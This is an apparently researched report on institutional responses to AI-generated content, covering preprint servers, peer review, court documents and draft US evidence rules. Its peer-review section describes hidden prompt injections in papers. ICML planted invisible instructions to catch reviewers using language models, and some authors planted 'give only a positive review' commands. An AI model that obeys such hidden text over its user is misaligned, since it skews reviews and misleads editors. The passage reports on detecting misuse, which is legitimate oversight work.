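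By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. The estimate covers whole collections, so it doesn't show which unmatched references in a particular paper are fabricated or which authors arXiv should ban.

Other studies find a rise but differ on its size. According to The Next Web, a study in *The Lancet* found fabricated references in one of every 2,828 PubMed Central papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first weeks of 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose by at least 2 percentage points, or one paper in 50, in every collection. That is about nine times the *Lancet* figure for 2025. Part of the gap may arise because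 Zhao and colleagues count every unmatched title above the baseline as fabricated. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports almost 300 affected papers among more than 17,000 from three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of the affected papers came from a single conference in late 2025.

Most of the affected papers that Zhao and colleagues found contained a few fabricated references among many real ones. On arXiv, the senior authors on these papers had published 62% fewer earlier papers than their counterparts on comparable papers, which gives some support to the stricter endorsement rule. Moderators tended to reject the affected papers, although they don't routinely check references, but 78.8% of the fabricated references still got through moderation. Peer review caught an even smaller share. When the researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references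 into journals, 85.3% of the fabricated references were still in the published versions.

The number of fabricated references makes the ban hard to enforce. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers posted to arXiv in August 2025 contained 3,353 of them. Even if each affected paper had three, moderators would have to investigate more than 1,100 papers a month. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that deciding so many cases and hearing the appeals could be onerous, but that punishing only a few authors would give the rest little reason to be careful. In the same article, Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner in Berlin, welcomed the ban because the field has many rules and few ways to enforce them.

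Vitomir Kovanovic, an education researcher, objects in ScienceAlert that the ban covers every author of a paper, including those who trusted a colleague with the references. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv wouldn't suspend a team of thousands and would leave the team to find the person responsible, but this doesn't help the other four people on a five-author paper when one of them is at fault.

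Kovanovic suggests having AI check the references and people examine the suspect ones. Figures from Zhao and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the work involved. Their arXiv papers had about 30 references each, so the submissions of September 2026 would contain about 1.2 million. Looking these up by hand, at a minute each, would take about 20,000 hours. The researchers' software left 1.54% of references unmatched before a final search on Google Scholar. At that rate, people would have to look up about 19,000 references, which would take around 310 hours.

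arXiv could then return a paper for correction before posting it, without having to prove that AI was involved. However, authors could run the same software before submitting. Fewer fabricated references would appear, but a clean reference list would then reveal less about whether the authors had read the rest of the paper.

### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Moderators used to limit unusually prolific submitters case by case, but the cap applies to everyone. Rejected papers count toward it because moderators spent time on them. arXiv also kept its 2024 limit of three active submissions at once.

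arXiv only has to count submissions to apply the cap. It doesn't need an AI detector, a declaration from authors or an assessment of the paper, so it can't wrongly accuse anyone of using AI. The NIH cap on grant applications has the same advantage.

A cap works best if a few people cause most of the trouble. In a statement quoted by Gault, Dietterich says that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

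In the earlier example, suppose that 1,000 people submit one paper each, and 400 of those papers are good. Another 100 people submit 20 each, and 100 of those 2,000 papers are good. A cap of two papers per person reduces the total from 3,000 to 1,200. If the heavy submitters choose their two at random, about 10 of their 200 papers will be good. Reviewers who check 1,000 of the 1,200 papers will then find about 342 good ones, compared with 167 if they check 1,000 without the cap. If each heavy submitter has one good paper and includes it, the figure rises to about 417.

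arXiv's cap on submissions counts only the person who submits a paper, not the co-authors, so its benefit disappears if each heavy submitter can find nine other people to submit for them. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the cap by taking turns. Avasthi (2026) points out that paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers, can do the same.

Avasthi thinks that productive researchers will therefore suffer more from the cap than the people it is aimed at. The examples are a laboratory with three papers ready after two years' work, a student posting thesis chapters and anyone with a conference deadline. A co-author can submit the laboratory's third paper, but a student or mathematician who works alone doesn't have that option. Authors may withdraw a paper before arXiv announces it without using up their allowance, while a rejection uses up half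 of it. Anyone with an unusual paper therefore has a reason to withdraw it early.

Avasthi also objects, more broadly, that volunteers' time now determines how fast science reaches the public, rather than the amount of research being done. Someone who uses AI to run analyses overnight may get from a question to a result in days, and will reach the limit first. This is a real drawback, but arXiv's moderators were already short of time before the cap. Without the cap, that shortage delays everyone's papers, including those of people who submit one a year.

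The cap also doesn't limit the total number of submissions to arXiv. About 20,200 people submitting two papers each would match the record set in September 2026. If AI mainly increases the number of people writing papers, rather than how many each person writes, the cap will have little effect.

Avasthi would rather use software to check more papers and give priority to those with a record of how the work was done, including raw data, code, version histories and logs of AI use. Honest researchers produce much of this anyway, and it is harder to fake than prose. But someone has to build and test the software, and Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that screening tools don't stay useful for long because AI models change and authors adapt.

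### Accountable authors and human moderators

The biology server bioRxiv and its medical counterpart medRxiv have not imposed a general cap so far. openRxiv, which runs both, wrote in *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (20 October 2026) that they had not yet received the "deluge" affecting other archives. Authors may use AI, but each must be a verifiable human affiliated with an organisation that can deal with misconduct allegations. They must also review the work, contribute to its interpretation and stand behind it.

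This is an accountability rule, close to Schuklenk's proposal for a guarantor but with an institution to contact if something goes wrong. It also prevents careful researchers with no affiliation from posting. Affiliation doesn't show that anyone checked the paper, so openRxiv also looks for signs that nobody did. Large numbers of fabricated references can lead to rejection, and so can a discussion section written entirely by AI, though the second criterion again raises the problem of establishing origin. openRxiv's staff use several automated tools but make the decisions, and authors can appeal. openRxiv also reserves the right to limit how often particular authors submit, which is more targeted than arXiv's cap but requires staff to decide whom to limit.

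SocArXiv, a smaller server for social science, relies even more on human judgement. In November 2025 it stopped accepting most papers about AI for around three months, to relieve its moderators and give them time to write a policy. The pause applied to papers based on their subject, regardless of their quality or whether a machine had written them. Philip Cohen, the server's director, announced the new policy in March 2026. Its aims include reducing the volume of AI-generated content and encouraging honest disclosure. SocArXiv won't defer to automated systems or promise "an algorithmically pure policy", and Cohen suggests that authors of machine-written papers try aiXiv, a server that accepts them.

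Human moderators can consider the whole paper and explain their decision to the author. But they may be worse than the best detectors at recognising AI text, since people who rarely use language models tend to do it badly. SocArXiv also wants to limit the time it spends on each paper, which makes careful judgement harder. It accepts independent researchers, whom bioRxiv's affiliation rule excludes, so it can't rely on an employer to investigate misconduct.

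### Reviews written by machines

Some reviewers have responded to the extra work by having a model write their reviews. Pangram's makers estimated that AI wrote 21% of the roughly 75,800 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and that more than half showed some AI use, according to *"Give only a Positive Review". What does Peer Review still certify?* An earlier study of four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 put AI use at 6.5% to 16.9%. The methods differ and Pangram's makers sell detectors, so the increase is less certain than the figures suggest.

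At *Organization Science*, over 30% of reviews show some AI involvement. The journal's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that these reviews are harder to read and focus more on theory than on data and methods. AI has therefore reduced the journal's capacity to check papers, because editors get fewer useful reports and have to spend more time on each paper themselves.

Origin matters more for a review than for a paper's prose. An editor requests a review to learn what a specialist thinks after reading the paper, so the review is partly evidence about that person's judgement. A model's opinion may also be useful, but the editor could get one sooner by asking the model directly.

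For its 2026 meeting, ICML let reviewers choose between two policies. Policy A banned language models entirely, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand the paper and polish the review. Authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers, but any who were also reviewers then had to be willing to follow it too. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A.

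To detect language model use, the organisers then hid instructions in the PDF of every submitted paper, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The instructions, invisible to a person reading the PDF, told any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. In tests, most models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time.

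The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. A person checked every case. The organisers put the probability of even one false accusation among all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001. They deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers because, in each case, the author designated to review for the conference in return was one of the offenders.

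The evidence for enforcing this origin rule was unusually good because the organisers had prepared it before anyone wrote a review. The reviewers had also agreed to the rule. But the papers were rejected for reasons unrelated to their content, which also penalised co-authors who may not have known about the reviews. Agarwal and colleagues stated that they did not judge whether the reviews were any good.

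They also admit that the trap was easy to avoid and that reviewers could have learned of it for almost the entire review period. It probably caught only careless reviewers who gave a model the PDF and copied its answer. The true number of violations is therefore unknown, and the method will catch fewer reviewers as more learn to remove the hidden text.

The editorial objects to the method itself. In 2025, journalists found at least 17 preprints in which authors had hidden instructions, such as "give only a positive review", for any model a reviewer might use. ICML used the same technique to enforce its rules, and the editorial warns that this draws institutions into a technical contest they can't win. That warning is more persuasive than the comparison with the preprints, because the preprint authors were trying to change the verdict and ICML only wanted to mark the text.

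In 2026, ICLR allowed reviewers to use an AI model if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Its organisers ran two detectors on every review but, according to the editorial, didn't base decisions on the scores alone. The organisers passed the scores to the area chairs, the senior researchers who supervise the reviewers, as one possible sign of a poor review. An area chair must then read a suspicious review closely enough to tell whether it engages with the paper, and area chairs, like reviewers, may not have the time.

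## Court filings and witness statements

Judges are as short of time as journal editors, but unlike editors, they can in most cases rely on an opposing side that reads every document and has a strong reason to find its mistakes. A lawyer's filing also suits an accountability rule because a named lawyer is responsible for it and anyone can look up the cases it cites. Witness statements are different because a court reads them to learn what someone remembers.

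English courts have many ways to punish a lawyer who misleads them, all of which predate lawyers' use of AI, according to the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). The council advises on the civil courts of England and Wales. A court can rebuke the lawyer publicly, make them pay the costs their conduct caused, strike out the case, refer the lawyer to a regulator or the police, or start contempt proceedings.

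### From a false citation to a penalty

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a homeless man challenged the council's failure to house him. His barrister's written grounds cited five cases that didn't exist. The council's lawyers couldn't find them and asked for an explanation. The law centre representing the man replied that any errors were easily explained and could be corrected, but gave no explanation.

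In spring 2025 a High Court judge ordered a barrister and a law centre to pay £2,000 each towards a council's costs. The barrister denied using AI, and the judge didn't decide whether that was true. The barrister had relied on cases that didn't exist, and that was enough to justify the order. An origin rule would have required the judge to settle the question of AI use before imposing any penalty.

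That June, two judges considered contempt proceedings. They reasoned that the barrister had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and denied it, and that either would be serious enough for contempt. They did not start proceedings, partly because the barrister was very junior, but they referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators.

Penalties like these haven't stopped the problem. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which contained more than 500 cases by the end of 2025. The total doesn't show how well penalties deter people, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Suppose lawyers' AI-assisted filings rise from 100,000 one year to 400,000 the next, and the number containing a false citation rises from 200 to 400. The error rate has halved even though the count has doubled. Many of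 the cases also involve people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose.

Invented cases are among the easier errors to catch. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) reports that AI more often cites real cases that are irrelevant, or that never considered the point in question, than it invents them. An opponent would need about 20 minutes to confirm that 20 cited cases exist, but ten hours to read them at half an hour each.

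### Bans, certificates and existing duties

Some judges want to know about AI use even when the citations are correct. The table compares several courts' rules, starting with the strictest for lawyers. The Northern Ireland entry comes from Keers's *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland’s new AI Practice Direction*.

| Court or judge | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Michael Newman, Southern District of Ohio (2023) | Using AI "in the preparation of any filing" | Forbidden, except for legal and internet search engines |
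| Magistrate Judge José Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2025) | A party or lawyer who "uses generative artificial intelligence" to prepare a filing | They must identify the passages, the tool and how they used it, and certify that they verified every citation |
| Northern District of Texas (2024) | A brief "prepared using generative artificial intelligence" | The first page must disclose this, and the judge may ask which parts |
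| Supreme Court of New South Wales, Practice Note SC Gen 23 | Using AI in written submissions | The author must verify that all citations exist and are accurate and relevant |
| Singapore courts | A request from the court | The user may have to declare that they followed the court's guidance |
| Northern Ireland, Practice Direction 06/2026 | Signing, filing or relying on a document | The person is responsible for it, with or without AI |

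Newman's ban is hard to apply now that legal and internet search engines show AI-written summaries. A lawyer who copies a sentence from one of these summaries has used AI, but may fall within the ban's exception for search engines.

Arteaga's order is more useful because it combines a disclosure rule with a check on content. An opponent who knows which passages came from a model can read those first. But disclosure becomes less informative as more lawyers use AI for every filing, while verified citations are just as valuable in a filing written without AI. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certificate of this kind in 2023 and dropped it in 2024, leaving lawyers under their existing duties.

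The New South Wales practice note sets stricter rules for evidence than for argument. An affidavit or witness statement must state that AI was not used to generate its content. In exceptional cases, a party may ask for permission to use AI to prepare an annex or exhibit.

Ireland's High Court has applied different rules to court filings and witness statements since 1 September 2026. *AI in High Court Documents* (McNicholas, 2026) explains that the court's practice direction followed a case in which AI-generated submissions cited non-existent authorities. Lawyers who submit inaccurate AI material may have to pay costs personally or face their regulator, according to The Journal's *Using AI in court?*. Affidavits and witness statements intended as evidence must also carry a specific declaration, according to DSBA's *New High Court Practice Direction HC142* (2026).

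### What the Civil Justice Council changed its mind about

The Civil Justice Council's working group considered all these options for England and Wales. It published proposals in February 2026 and a final report at the end of October. As of 1 December, the recommendations were with the committee that writes the civil court rules, so they were not yet binding.

| Subject | February proposal | October recommendation |
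|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' pleadings and written arguments | No declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | The same |
| Witness statements | For trial statements, the lawyer declares that AI did not generate the content, including by rephrasing it | Witnesses of fact declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance |
| Expert reports | The expert explains any use beyond administrative tasks and names the tools | The expert declares any use that generated or influenced the substance, with enough detail to test it |
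| Permission to use AI | A possible rule allowing parties to apply | No requirement to apply |
| People without lawyers | Outside the group's remit | Still outside it, but guidance is urgent |

The position on lawyers' own documents barely changed. The consultation found a strong consensus that existing professional duties were enough, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The working group had argued in February that it would soon be hard to tell when a lawyer had used AI, because it was becoming part of ordinary legal software. If declarations were compulsory, the court might also have to spend time deciding which uses counted. Naming the tool could suggest that it, rather than the lawyer, was responsible for the content.

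The Civil Justice Council's final report rejects a general duty for lawyers to name the AI tools they use, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The report recommends a new practice direction to bring together the existing rules on accuracy, checking and penalties.

Witness statements were harder to settle. Local Government Lawyer reported that, after the consultation closed, the group was still considering whether disclosure would help the courts or just complicate their work. It eventually made two changes to its February proposal.

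The first was to have the witness make the declaration instead of the lawyer. This makes sense because a lawyer can't know what a witness typed into a chatbot before their first meeting. But the witness may not understand the declaration as well as a lawyer would.

The second change was to the scope of the declaration. The February version would have ruled out using AI to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase the evidence. The October version covers tools that have "generated or influenced" the evidence's "substantive content", as quoted in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). The group stressed that the focus was on "the result of such use, not on the use itself". A witness could therefore use any tool that didn't affect the substance of the evidence.

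That line isn't clear. The group also wants evidence to be in the witness's own words, and a model can replace all the words without changing the facts. "Influenced" could also cover harmless help. Suppose a witness remembers that an accident happened on the last bank holiday in May, asks a chatbot for the date and puts it in the statement. The chatbot has supplied a fact, so a cautious witness might feel unable to sign. Lawyers have raised similar doubts about routine preparation and research, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*.

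### Why a witness's own words matter

A legal argument is just as strong if a model found the precedent that supports it. But often nobody else can check a witness's memory directly, so the court depends on the wording of the witness's statement.

Suppose a witness writes, "I think the van was blue, but it was getting dark." A model asked to make this clearer might produce "The van was blue." The new sentence may well be true and pass a fact-check. But the judge would no longer know that the witness was unsure, and that doubt could decide the case if someone else remembers a green van.

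The Court of Appeal dealt with a much worse example in *R v Gibson* in September 2026. Dolan and Hill describe how a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked it for a personal statement for sentencing. The officer wanted the statement to achieve "the highest sentence" and make the judge weep. The statement drew on what the victim had said, but the court thought it read like advocacy.

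The sentencing judge had relied on only two facts from the interview, that the attacker wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he would kill her. The Court of Appeal therefore found that the statement hadn't increased the sentence. It still called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and ruled that nobody should rely on a statement made this way in a criminal case.

Dolan and Hill argue that the real offence was corrupting the evidence, and that AI was only the means. That seems right, since the officer could have written the same speech by hand. English judges were already criticising lawyers in 2013 for filling witness statements with argument. The rule that evidence should be in the witness's own words is broader than a rule about machine origin, because it also limits what other people may add.

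A chatbot's suggested wording might also change what a witness later believes. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. Students who heard that the cars "smashed" into each other estimated just over 40 miles per hour on average, compared with 34 for those who heard "hit". If a chatbot's more dramatic verb had a similar effect, a witness could honestly sign a declaration containing evidence that the chatbot had influenced.

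### Experts can use AI if they explain how

An expert's report is evidence of professional judgement, but experts may have good reasons to use AI in their method. For example, an engineer might use a model to search 50,000 maintenance records for signs of metal fatigue. The other side then needs to know how the search worked and how the engineer checked the results, so disclosure is more useful than a ban.

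In a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, which the Civil Justice Council cites, 20% had used AI in that role. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped lead the working group, told experts in November 2026 to start disclosing such use immediately. Smith thinks the disclosure may need to cover the method and why AI was suitable for it, but the tool's name only in exceptional cases. She sees the main danger as "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent".

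So also describes a case where that may have happened. In *Cornwall Council v M*, an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to produce a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for a child, and a later addition to the report. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and couldn't give it much weight. Courts can therefore respond to AI use by trusting the evidence less, without excluding it or punishing anyone, but the family still loses an assessment it needed.

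### Translation, disability and redrafting

Translation is the easiest of the hard cases to handle, as long as someone keeps the original. English court rules already require a party who files a foreign-language statement to include a certified translation. In February the working group asked whether parties could use public machine translation if they named the tool. The other side could then run the original through the same tool or ask a human translator to check the translation.

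That safeguard is lost if a Portuguese-speaking witness describes an accident to a chatbot in Portuguese and keeps only the chatbot's English version. If the English statement says that the driver "ignored" a signal, the court can't tell whether the witness meant that the driver saw the signal and drove on or didn't notice it.

The working group treats accessibility software for people with disabilities as an administrative use that needs no declaration, along with transcription and spelling correction. This clearly covers a program that turns speech into text, but less clearly one that turns fragments into sentences. For example, a man who has difficulty speaking after a stroke might type "red coat push woman" and then pick "A man in a red coat pushed the woman" over the program's other suggestion, "A man in a red coat pushed past the woman".

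A witness might rely on a program to turn his typed words into sentences, choosing one for his statement and rejecting another. A strict ban on generated text would exclude the statement, and the court might never hear his account. A blanket exemption would let the statement in without showing how much of the wording he supplied. The court could instead allow the statement and keep his typed words and the rejected sentence with it, so that a lawyer could ask him about the difference.

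Redrafting by solicitors is the most awkward case because solicitors have always redrafted witness statements. In the Business and Property Courts, which handle large commercial disputes, a lawyer may take "primary responsibility for drafting" a trial witness statement. The content must come from the record or notes of the witness's account and not go beyond it. Dolan and Hill add that lawyers may properly suggest further topics if a statement leaves out a relevant issue.

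One reason to let a solicitor, but not a model, turn an hour of rambling notes into six clear pages is that the solicitor knows the rules, signs a certificate in these courts and can lose the right to practise. But a solicitor can also edit out a witness's doubts, and legal privilege usually keeps the notes and drafts from the other side. A conversation with a model may leave a fuller record than a solicitor's interview. The working group noted that AI-drafted statements could mislead without a duty to keep notes or a recording of the interview. Such a duty would be just as useful when a person drafts the statement.

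### How a false declaration might come out

In its mid-2026 update, the working group asked whether existing safeguards, including statements of truth and cross-examination, were enough (quoted in Legal Futures, *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI*, 2026). Cross-examination can test whether witnesses remember what their statements describe. If a witness has stated that a car "proceeded at excessive velocity", a lawyer can ask where the witness was standing, what the car passed and why it seemed fast. Someone who saw the car should be able to answer in ordinary language, while someone who adopted a chatbot's description may struggle.

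Questioning a witness in court is not a reliable check on a statement, because nervous people can struggle to answer and a dishonest witness can rehearse. Most civil cases settle before trial, so nobody questions their witnesses in court. An AI detector wouldn't solve this either, because it might flag harmless rewording and miss an invented detail that the witness typed by hand.

Records of the conversation with an AI are much better evidence. In a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court, investigators found that the complainant had used AI to prepare for court. According to Legal Futures, the complainant's phone held a summary of what they remembered, followed by cross-examination-style questions and suggested answers. The judge stopped the case, ruling that the defendant couldn't have a fair trial.

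*UK trial halts over witness’ AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered a retrial. Lady Justice May pointed out that coaching by a person usually happens in private and leaves no complete record. Here, everything the AI "coach" had provided was on record, and the jury could see all of it. Police had also recorded the complainant's main evidence soon after the complaint, so the jury could compare it with the later answers.

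A declaration on a written statement wouldn't have caught this, because the AI preparation was for answers in court. The search of the complainant's phone was "broad and intrusive", and if courts allowed such searches whenever someone suspected AI use, some people might not report crimes. A narrower request for the relevant conversations would do less harm, although a dishonest witness could delete them first.

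### People without lawyers

An accountability rule is much weaker against people who represent themselves. They must not knowingly mislead the court, but they have no regulator, and many can't easily check legal research. They also have the most to gain from AI, which may be the only legal help they can afford. The Civil Justice Council noted in February that requiring them to declare AI use might at least warn judges about possible errors, but that people might ignore the requirement.

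Northern Ireland's practice direction, which takes effect on 6 January 2027, gives people without lawyers the same duties as everyone else. Keers, a barrister, welcomes much of the direction but objects that these people may not have the same means of meeting them. A tenant facing eviction may find a judgment free online and not realise that a later case overruled it, whereas a solicitor can look up a doubtful precedent in a paid database and knows how to read it.

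Their filings can also take up a lot of a judge's time even if every citation is real. Dolan and Hill describe AI-generated submissions that repeat the same point in slightly different words and give trivial arguments as much space as important ones. Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the working group, has suggested a strict page limit for people setting out their own claims, according to Legal Futures. Like arXiv's cap on submissions, a page limit is easy to enforce and doesn't require anyone to prove AI use. It could also make people decide which of their arguments matter, though someone with a complicated case and no legal training may leave out an important one.

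Courts could also use software to search for each cited case when a document arrives. This would matter most when neither side has a lawyer, because the judge can't count on an opponent to find mistakes. As with the similar suggestion for arXiv, people could then correct invented citations before anyone relied on them.

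## Machine-generated evidence and suspected deepfakes in court

Some evidence comes from a machine rather than a lawyer or a witness. A program may conclude that two photographs show the same person, or a phone may hold a video that appears to show a man threatening his neighbour. The judge has to decide whether the program's conclusion is reliable and whether the video is authentic, meaning a real recording of that man. Someone can test the program's reliability on photographs of known people. The video's authenticity depends on where it came from, because a fake can look exactly like a recording of a real threat.

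In the United States, a committee of judges, lawyers and officials drafts changes to the rules of evidence for federal courts. It has drafted Rule 707 for machines' conclusions and Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, but neither is in force.

### The gap that Rule 707 would close

The existing Rule 702 governs expert testimony. A party calling an expert must convince the judge that, more likely than not, (a) the expert's knowledge will help the jury, (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, (c) it comes from reliable methods, and (d) the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. If the expert relied on an AI tool, the judge examines the tool in the same way. But the rule refers to witnesses, so it doesn't clearly apply when a party submits a printout of the tool's output or calls an employee who only ran the tool.

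That party can use Rule 901 instead. It requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party claims. The agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describes an example, *United States v. Gafford*. A woman whose mail had gone missing posted an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her home and traced it to the defendant's address. She couldn't explain how the device worked, but she had tested it by posting it to her brother. The appeals court accepted this.

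Another judge applied the same rule more strictly in *United States v. Gogic*, a drug-trafficking case. Prosecutors offered spreadsheets of intercepted messages, and the defence's experts thought AI had probably helped to create the spreadsheets. The prosecutors' only support for them was a certificate stating that the files came from a European storage device. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without further evidence of their accuracy.

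The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would apply to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The judge could admit the evidence only if it met requirements (a) to (d) of Rule 702. The rule would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as a mercury thermometer.

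Rule 707 therefore applies to evidence because a machine produced it, but judges that evidence by its content. Unlike most rules based on origin, it doesn't treat machines worse than people, since a human expert has to meet the same four requirements. Courts also rarely have to work out whether a machine produced the evidence, because the party offering it usually says so. A party that hid the machine's role would have to present the conclusion as a person's. That person would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702, because ordinary witnesses can't give expert opinions.

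### An accounting report without an accountant

Suppose a company accuses its former bookkeeper of stealing through false invoices. An AI program examines 40,000 payments and flags 200 of them, worth $310,000, as probably fraudulent. The office manager who ran the program can say which files went into it, but not how it reached its answer.

Under Rule 901, the manager's testimony might be enough to put the report before a jury. Under Rule 707, the company would also have to meet the four requirements. The report would probably help the jury, since few jurors could examine 40,000 payments themselves. The data would be sufficient only if the company had included all the relevant records, such as refunds. To show that the method was reliable, the company would need results from accounts where investigators already knew which payments were fraudulent. It would also have to show that those results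 applied to its own accounts, because a program tested on large banks might misclassify a small firm's irregular payments.

Suppose the tests show that the program wrongly flags 0.3% of honest payments. 0.3% of 40,000 is 120, so more than half of the 200 flagged payments could be honest. The judge might exclude the report because of this. If an accountant checked the 200 payments and testified about them, Rule 702 would apply instead. Neither rule would cover a plain list of the payments, because it contains no expert opinion.

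Courts have examined experts' use of AI tools. In *Matter of Weber*, a dispute over a trust, an expert had checked a calculation of damages with Microsoft Copilot but couldn't remember the prompt or name Copilot's sources. The New York court repeatedly entered the same prompt into Copilot and got a different figure each time. It found the expert's calculations untrustworthy. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, by contrast, a federal judge accepted an expert who had used ChatGPT only to confirm conclusions based on decades of engineering experience.

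Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, sees such cases as the best argument for Rule 707. If a party must prove that a tool is reliable when an expert uses it, the party should have to prove the same when there is no expert.

### Objections to the rule

The committee received 59 written comments on Rule 707. Three supported it outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

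Many critics thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. One lawyer worried about fetal heart monitors and dashcam videos, and another pointed out that a machine had produced the letter containing the comment. Capra replied that the rule covers only output equivalent to an expert's opinion, whereas a dashcam just records what happens. The boundary is less clear in the AirTag case, which Capra cited as the kind of result that Rule 707 should prevent. An AirTag only reports a location, which seems closer to a thermometer reading than to an expert's opinion.

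Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, gave a clearer example at the committee's May 2026 meeting, according to the minutes in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. A program that only copies a phone's contents may not need an expert, but an AI tool that then looks for patterns in the messages or infers relationships between people is doing an expert's work.

Other critics objected to borrowing the test from Rule 702. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) argued that judges shouldn't have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit algorithms. But a separate test would hold the same program to one standard when an accountant relied on it and to another when an office manager printed its report.

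The most serious objection was that the rule might let in evidence that judges would otherwise exclude. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A company might take it as permission to do without an expert, which would save a fee and leave the other side with nobody to cross-examine. The American Civil Liberties Union supported the rule but wanted it to require an expert. It said that prosecutors often rely on police officers who know how to use an investigative tool but not how it works.

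Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who helped develop the rule, replied that "the status quo already allows this" (quoted in Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). The AirTag case supports her reply. Still, if a rule described how to do without an expert, more lawyers might try it.

The Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that AI evidence offered without an expert was still a hypothetical problem, and that judges could already demand an expert under their general powers. Shapiro also warned that many common tools combine AI with other technology, so lawyers would argue over which ones the rule covered. Owens disagreed that the problem was hypothetical, because federal defenders were already seeing such evidence. Prosecutors and defenders have opposite interests here, but the Federal Magistrate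 Judges Association also preferred to wait to see what problems arose.

### A new draft and a long delay

In May 2026, the committee considered three revised versions of the rule and preferred the middle one. Under this version, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances", the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

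The new draft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", as defined in a 2020 statute, and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It does not apply to facts that judges can accept without proof, such as a distance from Google Maps.

A note to the draft suggests that judges consider, among other things, whether anyone independent has evaluated the system and whether someone could reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, but studies showing a low error rate can justify admitting it.

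Those studies must resemble the case at hand. The agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describes a system that learned to identify horses by a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. The system could score perfectly on more pictures from the same collection and still fail to recognise horses in pictures without the tag.

The committee could have published the new version for comment but decided to hear from specialists first. Overley (2026) called this a dramatic delay in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether Rules 707 and 901(c) were necessary and workable, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

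Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The obstacles include the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

### Who has to prove that a recording is genuine

Suppose a tenant has a recording of a phone call in which the landlord threatens to change the locks, and the landlord denies making the call. Under Rule 901, the tenant can have a friend who knows the landlord's voice testify that it is the voice on the recording, and the jury will probably hear the recording. But a good AI copy would also sound like the landlord, so the friend's testimony does little to rule out a fake.

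Draft Rule 901(c) would add two steps between the friend's testimony and the jury, shown in the middle rows of the table.

| Step | Who must act | What they must show | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary authentication | Tenant | Enough for a reasonable jury to find the recording genuine | The judge excludes it |
| Challenge | Landlord | Enough for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated all or part of it | The ordinary standard still applies |
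| Response | Tenant | That the recording is more likely than not genuine | The judge excludes it |
| Trial | Either side | Any evidence for or against the recording | The jury decides what to believe |

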